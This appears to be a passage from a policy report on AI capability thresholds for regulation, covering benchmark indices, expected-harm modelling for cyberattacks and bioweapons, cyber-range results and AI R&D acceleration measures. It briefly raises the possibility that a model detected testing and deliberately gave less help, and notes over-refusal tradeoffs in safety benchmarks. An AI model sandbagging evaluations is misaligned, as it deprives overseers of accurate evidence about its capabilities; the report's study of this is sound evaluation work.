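The maximum score is 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, which a model would get by answering every question on all four benchmarks correctly. In early 2025 the top model in the example, o3-mini, already scored 3.11. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly all score close to the maximum, and two models that both got 98% on every benchmark would get the same 4.70 even if one was far more capable.

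This is a problem for the EU because its definition is relative. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to be set close to their level, where the formula can no longer tell models apart. If the law instead fixed the threshold permanently at GPT-4o's level, the formula would still work, because today's leading models would all be well above that level.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing saturated benchmarks every six months. But each new basket would have its own scale, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model.

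### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, even though no model has been tested on every benchmark, so it doesn't have to be started again with each new set of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. It adapts item response theory from educational testing, where the theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

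Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This makes an S-shaped curve. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Far below that point the score is close to zero, and far above it close to 100%. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a score there reveals little about how capable the model is. With a slope of 1, the curve gives these values:

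| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Suppose there is an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 1, and set the easy test's difficulty at 0. A model called Ada has taken only the easy test and scored 73%, so its capability is 1. Another model, Bea, has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is still unknown.

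A third model, Cal, took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. It scored 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Cal's capability, at 3. This puts Bea's capability at 3 too, two units above Ada's, even though Bea's percentage was lower. The curve predicts that if they swapped tests, Bea would score about 95% on the easy one and Ada about 12% on the hard one.

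Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 results, about a fifth of the results they would have had from testing every model on every benchmark. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these had too few links to the rest. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and the current version uses a statistical method that also estimates uncertainty.

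The scale's main advantage over the Joint Research Centre formula is that it has no maximum. When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one, and any model with useful scores on both links them. This only works if someone keeps writing harder tests. It also takes time to place a new test accurately, because most models score near zero on it at first, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

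### What an ECI value does not mean

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so the ratio between two scores doesn't measure how much more capable one model is. GPT-5's score is 15% higher on this scale, but it was between a third and a half higher on the original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version.

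An ECI value is easier to understand when translated into benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scores 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

Equal steps on the combined scale may not represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the curve that the researchers chose to relate capability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fit the data about as well. The two shapes imply different distances between models, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. The size of the steps matters much more for a rule based on how fast capability is growing than for a threshold based on a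 reference model, which only requires ranking models.

The order itself is uncertain for models that are close together. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a similar scale from the benchmark results of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that scale, the standard deviation across models is 1, and the typical uncertainty in a model's capability is 0.12. A regulator would need to decide whether to treat a model that close to the threshold as having crossed it.

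An index built for research would also cause some problems in law. Epoch AI recalculates all the values together when it adds data, so a model that nobody has retested can shift slightly and cross a legal threshold because of other models' results. A regulator could prevent this by freezing one version of the index for a fixed period. It would also have to specify which tests developers must run, since they could otherwise publish only their flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this selection bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

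The choice of benchmarks also affects the values. Ho and colleagues note that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to popular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on those they don't, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though a legal threshold would give developers new reasons to tune their models to score higher or lower.

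The most serious limitation for safety is that a single number hides specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general one leaves out, so it is a better starting point for a threshold on hacking.

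### Safety tests as a second trigger

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A model might excel at mathematics but give an attacker little practical help, while a weaker one might know a great deal about pathogens or readily help with a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a second trigger alongside the capability score. The regulator would also consider the model's results on safety benchmarks, which test directly for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. A third criterion, from another study in the same series, would be how widely people use the model.

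Safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren also recommends starting with a cheap screen. All general-purpose models would take a basket of capability benchmarks like the one above, plus some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated conversations with users. Models with low scores and no warning signs would generally need no further testing. The rest would take detailed tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis would also take detailed tests, even if its general score was low.

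This screen could miss some of the models the second trigger is meant to catch. Suppose a model is mediocre overall but unusually good at finding software flaws, and its developer sells it as an ordinary assistant. It would fall below the capability threshold and might show no sign of manipulation or loss of control, so nobody would give it the cyber tests. Adding a short biology quiz and a few hacking tasks to the first round would catch many of these models with little extra effort.

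Vanschoren considers cyber benchmarks fairly mature but says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks cover only narrow problems, and some use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Their results can still be informative. For example, many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard.

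The evidence for averaging results into a single score is weaker for safety than for capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for underlying traits that could explain the differences in how 192 models scored on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the variation and fit the data poorly. Three traits explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

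Scores on some of the tests are even negatively correlated. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that merely look harmful. A developer could therefore raise its model's score on the first kind of test by making it refuse more requests of every kind. In an average, the gain and the loss might cancel out, and the regulator would see no change.

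Refusal tests also don't measure dangerous ability. A model may know how to make a weapon but refuse to explain it, and if its weights are public, users can train it to stop refusing. For a misuse threshold, testing what the model can do without its safeguards is more informative than counting refusals. A second trigger would therefore work better as a separate limit for each kind of harm than as one overall safety score.

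## How could a threshold be derived from expected harm?

A score on a hacking test can show that one model is a better hacker than another, but not what level of skill is too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues propose setting that level by working back from a limit on risk. Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks and biological weapons in July 2026, by estimating how much damage a model would add (for AI research they used their speed rule instead). They arrived at a precise threshold for cyberattacks, though it depended little on the damage estimate. They found no usable threshold for biology.

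### Attempts, success and harm

Expected harm is the average damage to expect in a year, given how likely each outcome is. For one type of attack, the formula is:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

In phishing, for example, criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there would be 80 million attempts a year, that 10% would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000, which gives a baseline of $80 billion a year. Analysts subtract this baseline from the harm they expect with AI, because only the added harm counts against a model. They then add up the differences for every type of attack to get the total added harm.

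Their worked example simplifies the formula. They assume that AI leads to 20% more phishing attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in harm. They keep the success rate of the original 80 million attempts unchanged. If those attackers also used AI and succeeded 12% of the time, the full formula would give $35.2 billion, nearly double their figure.

The chance of a successful attack is usually the product of the chances of getting through each stage. For an attack on a company network, Anterola and colleagues list eight stages, from scouting the target to profiting from the break-in. Each stage has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance of getting through all eight is only about 8%. A model that helps with a stage where attackers often fail can therefore raise the total a lot, while help with a stage they nearly always pass makes little difference.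 Attackers who can try several routes have a better chance than they would with any one of them. If phishing works 40% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 30%, an attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time, assuming the two are independent.

The last step is to adjust for how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues set the multiplier at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. Publishing the weights doubles the multiplier, because users can copy the model and remove its safety training. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts it to 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, but only to 0.09 for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish but acceptable to release to vetted customers.

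### Connecting a test score to the formula

The formula doesn't mention benchmarks, so analysts need a way to get from a score to its factors. Anterola and colleagues take theirs from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. Cybersecurity offers about 560 combinations, so analysts keep the most plausible and representative ones.
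2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the stages of the attack and the damage.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for factors in the risk estimate. In practice these are mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the score rises.
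6. Combine the estimates into an overall range for the harm.

In the fifth step, experts see about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to get through a given stage of the attack using a model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. They answer alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. They also give a range around each estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the harm each time. The result could be "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". A regulator that had set its limit at $1 billion a year could use that score as the threshold.

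All of this depends on a good indicator. Murray and colleagues set three tests for one:

- **Unsaturated:** the best models score well below the maximum.
- **Validated:** researchers accept the benchmark as a meaningful measure. Murray and colleagues judge this by citations and leaderboards, but Anterola and colleagues ask for independent replication, which is much harder to achieve.
- **Relevant to the risk:** the tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do, and experts in the field have confirmed this.

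The method is slow because one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, therefore used human experts for only one scenario and experimented with using AI models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues found that when these simulated experts estimated the same effect from two similar benchmarks, their answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the simulated experts closely matched only one of two groups of human experts.

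There is some evidence that human review catches errors. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this was one person checking for large errors, so it is weak evidence that the other nine were accurate. A better check, which Murray and colleagues hope to do, would be to predict the result of an uplift study before anyone runs it. They also predict a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once models master a benchmark called BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

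Two weaknesses would lead the method to underestimate risk. The ranges describe experts' uncertainty about the average outcome, so they can miss rare disasters that do far more harm than the average outcome. And if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, every estimate based on the score will be too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose model might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor, because people use the model for almost anything.

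### A simulated company network

Anterola and colleagues applied the three tests to several cyber benchmarks. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, failed because the best models already scored about 93%. BountyBench left plenty of room for higher scores, but they judged that it covered only one phase of an attack. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 real software flaws, and the best success rate on the full set was about 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on OpenAI's own version, which used a subset of the tasks. A rule that named CyberGym without specifying the tasks and setup would leave developers a lot of freedom to choose them.

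Their main choice was The Last Ones, the simulated company network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat. Testers use such networks, called cyber ranges, to measure whether a model can carry out a complete intrusion. This one has about 20 machines and 32 steps. According to The Decoder, the model starts without passwords and must find weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

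The table shows the results Anterola and colleagues used. Models could process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, except GPT-4o, which was limited to 10 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
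| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Some of these numbers are not settled. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview at first completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The figure of 6 comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, when AISI had received a newer version of the model. The difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one could not. The May report also gives 3 completions for GPT-5.5 instead of 2.

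The range is relevant to the risk because it requires a model to carry an attack through to the end, but it is easier than most real targets. It has no defenders watching the network, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The range also falls short of the stricter version of the validation test, since nobody has independently replicated the results. It was unsaturated in July, as required, but by December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

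### The proposed floor

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards if it completes the whole range even once, using a fixed test setup and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. They call this a floor because it is a common minimum, and any company could set a stricter threshold. Crossing it would not automatically block a release, but the company would have to assess the risk and show that its safeguards were good enough.

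They prefer "any completion" to a pass mark such as 5% because a specific percentage invites arguments about why it isn't 4% or 6%. No model released before 2026 had finished the range, so the first completions marked a visible change in what models could do. The two leading models of April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, would both have crossed this floor, so Anthropic would have had a duty to respond even though its own policy had no cyber threshold. The floor is fairly lenient, however, because GPT-5.3 Codex would have stayed below it even though OpenAI already treated that model as High for cybersecurity.

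The token budget must be fixed because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed budget, a developer could keep its model below the floor by ending each attempt early. But a model that stays below the floor on a fixed budget could still complete the range for an attacker who uses more tokens.

The floor is the lowest of several levels. Higher levels would cover models that find software flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended networks without help. Anterola and colleagues think AI has already reached the first of these higher levels for open-source software, where TitanCA, a system of AI agents, found 203 previously unknown flaws. They suggest CyberGym's full set as a test for this level but don't set a pass mark, so only the lowest level is ready to use.

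### What ten attempts can show

Anterola and colleagues base their rule on an exact lower confidence bound so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. This bound is roughly the lowest true success rate that fits the data. A model crosses the floor if the bound is above zero.

Unfortunately, this rule is equivalent to requiring at least one completion, so it gives no protection against a single lucky run. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so one success is enough to rule zero out. At the usual 95% confidence level, one completion in ten attempts gives a lower bound of 0.25%, just above zero.

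A regulator that wanted good evidence of a success rate above 5% would need 3 completions in 10 attempts, which give a lower bound of 6.7%. Two completions give a lower bound of only 2.5%, so GPT-5.5's result in the table would not have crossed this stricter threshold. The next table shows how often each rule would catch models with different true success rates in ten attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of at least 1 completion | Chance of at least 3 completions |
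|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 60% | more than 99% | 99% |

The original rule may still be better for safety. A model can't complete 32 steps by guessing, so even one completion is evidence of ability. Attackers can also try repeatedly. With a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The stricter rule would avoid flagging models that rarely succeed, but with ten attempts it would miss a model with a 20% success rate about two thirds of the time.

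The original rule can also miss models. A model with a true success rate of 20% would score zero in ten attempts about 11% of the time. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which suggests that it was well short of finishing. Their figure may therefore be right, but the completion count alone doesn't establish it. The evidence for Opus 4.5 is weaker than the table suggests, because AISI ran only five attempts with the full 100 million tokens. A model with a 20% success rate would fail all five about a third of the time.

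More attempts would fix most of this. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one completion. With 50 attempts, the stricter rule would require 7 completions and catch a model with a 20% success rate about 90% of the time. Anterola and colleagues say that testers must fix the number of attempts in advance but don't say what it should be. Someone other than the developer should choose it, because a developer that wants to stay below the floor benefits from running as few attempts as possible.

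Running 50 long attempts on every model would be expensive. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. A regulator could use a similar tool to save money on clear cases. The regulator would need to set the stopping rule beforehand, so that testers couldn't stop whenever the result suited them, and account for the rule in the confidence bound.

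### Why the dollar figures are only illustrative

Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were available to everyone. They present this figure as an illustration of the method, which is appropriate given its inputs.

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack using their own estimates, chosen to add up to $500 billion. They also estimate the effects of AI and of release conditions themselves. They did not consult a panel of experts or run the simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend, so the result has no proper margin of error. Two of their figures for the chance of success in attacks on company networks differ about sevenfold: cyber-range tests suggest 60%, while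 multiplying the probabilities for each stage of the attack gives about 8%. They point out this discrepancy but do not resolve it.

Most of the estimate also doesn't depend on the test. About $49.7 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crimes such as phishing, and the calculation for these doesn't use the range results. A model that never completed the range would still add about $49.9 billion. If a regulator set the limit at $1 billion a year, models with no completions would already be far over it, so the calculation gives no reason to set the threshold at the first completion. Anterola and colleagues say that the floor would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That protects the floor from errors in the estimate, but it also means that they haven't derived the threshold from expected harm.

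The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders, who can use it to filter phishing messages and to find and repair flaws. Anterola and colleagues think these defences are most advanced against the low-skill crimes that make up most of the total. The estimate would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the harm from those crimes, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

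In that last case, the range results would matter a great deal. On the same inputs, a model with no completions would add only about $0.25 billion a year, and the total would reach $1 billion at a completion rate of about 2.5%, which is close to the proposed floor. This shows how a threshold could follow from a harm limit if the inputs were reliable. But nobody has shown that defenders would cancel all the extra low-skill crime and none of the extra attacks on company networks, as this case requires.

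The $1 billion limit is also a loose comparison. It comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, where it applies to damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so a total above $1 billion does not mean that a model would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

The exercise is more useful for working out what safeguards must achieve. To reduce added harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion, which meets that target. Whether a real access scheme does so depends on things an auditor could measure, such as how often impostors pass identity checks and how often users get around the model's refusals. Regulators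 could ask for this evidence even if they don't trust the totals.

### Why biology has no usable threshold yet

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply it and concluded that the evidence is too limited to support a threshold.

In cybersecurity, analysts can check and correct their estimates against records of how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. Biology has no comparable record, because sophisticated biological attacks have been extremely rare in modern times. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk so far. But it doesn't show how likely a hypothetical group would be to succeed, or how much an AI model would improve its chances.

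Experts can still estimate expected harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the researcher Luca Righetti had earlier used historical studies, expert judgement and forecasts to turn test results into estimates of the likelihood and damage of bioterrorism. Such work makes people's assumptions explicit and helps show where they disagree. But a company that disliked a threshold based on these estimates could dispute them, and there would be no attack data to settle the argument.

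The method also needs a test that is unsaturated, validated and complete, meaning it covers the whole path from an idea to actual harm. No biological test meets all three requirements. Written tests are easy to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge, and models have saturated some of them. Trials in which people work on a task with a model's help resemble the real problem more closely, but the most complete ones come from Anthropic alone, and other laboratories can't replicate them.

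The results of those trials are hard to interpret. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

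Even a large, well-measured gain in knowledge might not change the danger much if attackers would still almost certainly fail for lack of practical skills or materials. But Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that AI and laboratory automation are making some of the practical steps easier. A threshold based on knowledge tests could therefore trigger too early, while one that relied on practical obstacles could trigger too late.

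A model would cross their preferred threshold if expert estimates, combined by simulation, showed that it multiplied an attacker's overall chance of success by more than a factor set in advance, such as 2, and that the improvement came mainly from the practical stages. Nobody has yet produced the estimates this requires, but a research consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI is working on the problem, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling. For now, any biological threshold has to rest on expert judgement about incomplete tests, as the companies' existing ones do.

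## Can a threshold rest on the speed or overall level of AI progress?

Analysts can break a biological attack into stages, even if they can't put reliable numbers on each stage. They can't yet do that for AI that automates AI research. Anterola and colleagues expect such automation to make other dangers worse, partly because new models might be harder to understand. They don't try to estimate the harm, because nothing like it has happened before, and instead propose a threshold on the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on the overall level of progress, measured by how well models predict text.

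### Five times faster than trend

Anterola and colleagues started from the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and looked for a minimum that all three had implicitly accepted. They settled on a version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number:

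rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / years between the two releases

The threshold is crossed if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the releases are at least three months apart. Only models that beat all of the company's earlier ones count. If a company releases models more often than every three months, testers compare the new model with the latest one released at least three months before it.

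Claude Mythos Preview, from April 7, 2026, makes a good test case. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older. The comparison is therefore with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

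Anterola and colleagues' baseline is the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of 175. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 and ignoring the three-month condition raises the ratio only to 3.29.

The choice of baseline years could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Anterola and colleagues would accept a trend from 2018–2024 or from 2024 alone, and expect the second to be "somewhat higher" if progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and nearly all of Anthropic's baseline period falls after that. If Anthropic's earlier pace was slower by the same proportion, a baseline from before the change would be about 8.6 points a year. Mythos Preview would then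 come out at 5.1 times the baseline, just over the threshold. This is a rough calculation, since Epoch AI's figure describes the whole industry.

### Fast progress that never triggers the rule

A company can also gain a lot of extra capability without its pace of progress ever reaching five times the baseline. The table shows extra progress in years of normal progress, calculated by subtracting one from the pace (as a multiple of the baseline) and multiplying the result by the number of years that pace lasts.

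| Pace relative to baseline | Duration | Extra progress | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 months | 1.0 year | Yes |
| 2 times | 12 months | 1.0 year | No |
| 2.66 times (Mythos Preview) | 12 months | 1.7 years | No |
| 4.9 times | 12 months | 3.9 years | No |

At Mythos Preview's pace, a company would take about seven months to gain the extra progress that the rule's minimum case produces in three. It could continue at that pace for years without crossing the threshold.

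Anterola and colleagues do the calculation in the first two rows to argue that OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling are equivalent, if OpenAI's "several months" means three and Anthropic's doubling lasts a year. But the two are equivalent only in the total progress they produce, so a rule that requires the higher speed doesn't cover a company that reaches the same total more slowly. They accept that the rule is lenient, because they want a minimum that every company should be willing to adopt.

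There is some reason to care about speed as well as the total, because people who build defences and write rules have less time to respond when a year's worth of extra progress arrives in three months instead of twelve. That could justify a stricter response to a sudden jump, but it wouldn't justify ignoring a steady doubling. A simple fix would be to add a second trigger that fires when a company gets a full year ahead of its old trend, however long that takes. At Mythos Preview's pace, Anthropic would have reached that point around the start of July 2026.

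The timing of releases can also hide a period of fast progress. Suppose a company improves its models at five times the normal pace for three months, then at the normal pace for six, and releases nothing until the end. Its average pace over the nine months is only 2.3 times normal. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date when a model becomes available inside the company. That date is often secret, so they suggest that outside auditors may have to examine capabilities between releases.

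Even with perfect dates, the rule measures only past progress. Developers achieved the measured gain before the new model could help them, so by the time a model crosses the threshold, the next round of progress may already be faster. The score also can't show why progress sped up, which might be because a company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether computing power jumped at the same time, but they would consider extra safeguards either way, because faster progress makes other dangers arrive sooner whatever its cause.

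### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's threshold depends on both the speed of progress and its cause. The April 2026 version that Anterola and colleagues quote has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling.

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years of ordinary progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power would normally increase effective scale ninefold each year, a doubled rate would increase it 81-fold in one year, because the second year's ninefold gain multiplies the first.

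Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' productivity. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if the estimate is right, progress may not have doubled, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide.

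Anthropic's early evidence on this question was weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The section relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that the argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

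### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic then gave METR much closer access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

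METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

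Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The two explanations have quite different implications for a threshold, and the published data aren't enough to tell which is right.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that it was uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

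On these figures, Anthropic is far from the five-times rule. But a year at 1.9 times the old pace produces 0.9 years of extra progress, almost as much as in the rule's minimum case.

It is much harder to say whether Anthropic has met its own definition of doubling, because METR's range includes cases on both sides of the threshold. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. That falls short if the April wording is taken literally, since it compares progress with a world without significant AI help. If progress were three times as fast as before, with the same share of the increase due to AI, the factor would be about 2.1, which would meet the threshold.

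Neither Anthropic nor METR declared the threshold crossed on the evidence from that summer. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

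Readers can't check much of this. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of data that both METR and Anthropic researchers find hard to interpret. A regulator enforcing a speed threshold would need to see the unredacted evidence.

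### A limit on pretraining loss

Two and a half weeks later, OpenAI published some data that AI companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

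loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A lower loss is better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale, as e^loss. In this example it is 2, which matches the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the values in the table. The last column converts them to probabilities, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

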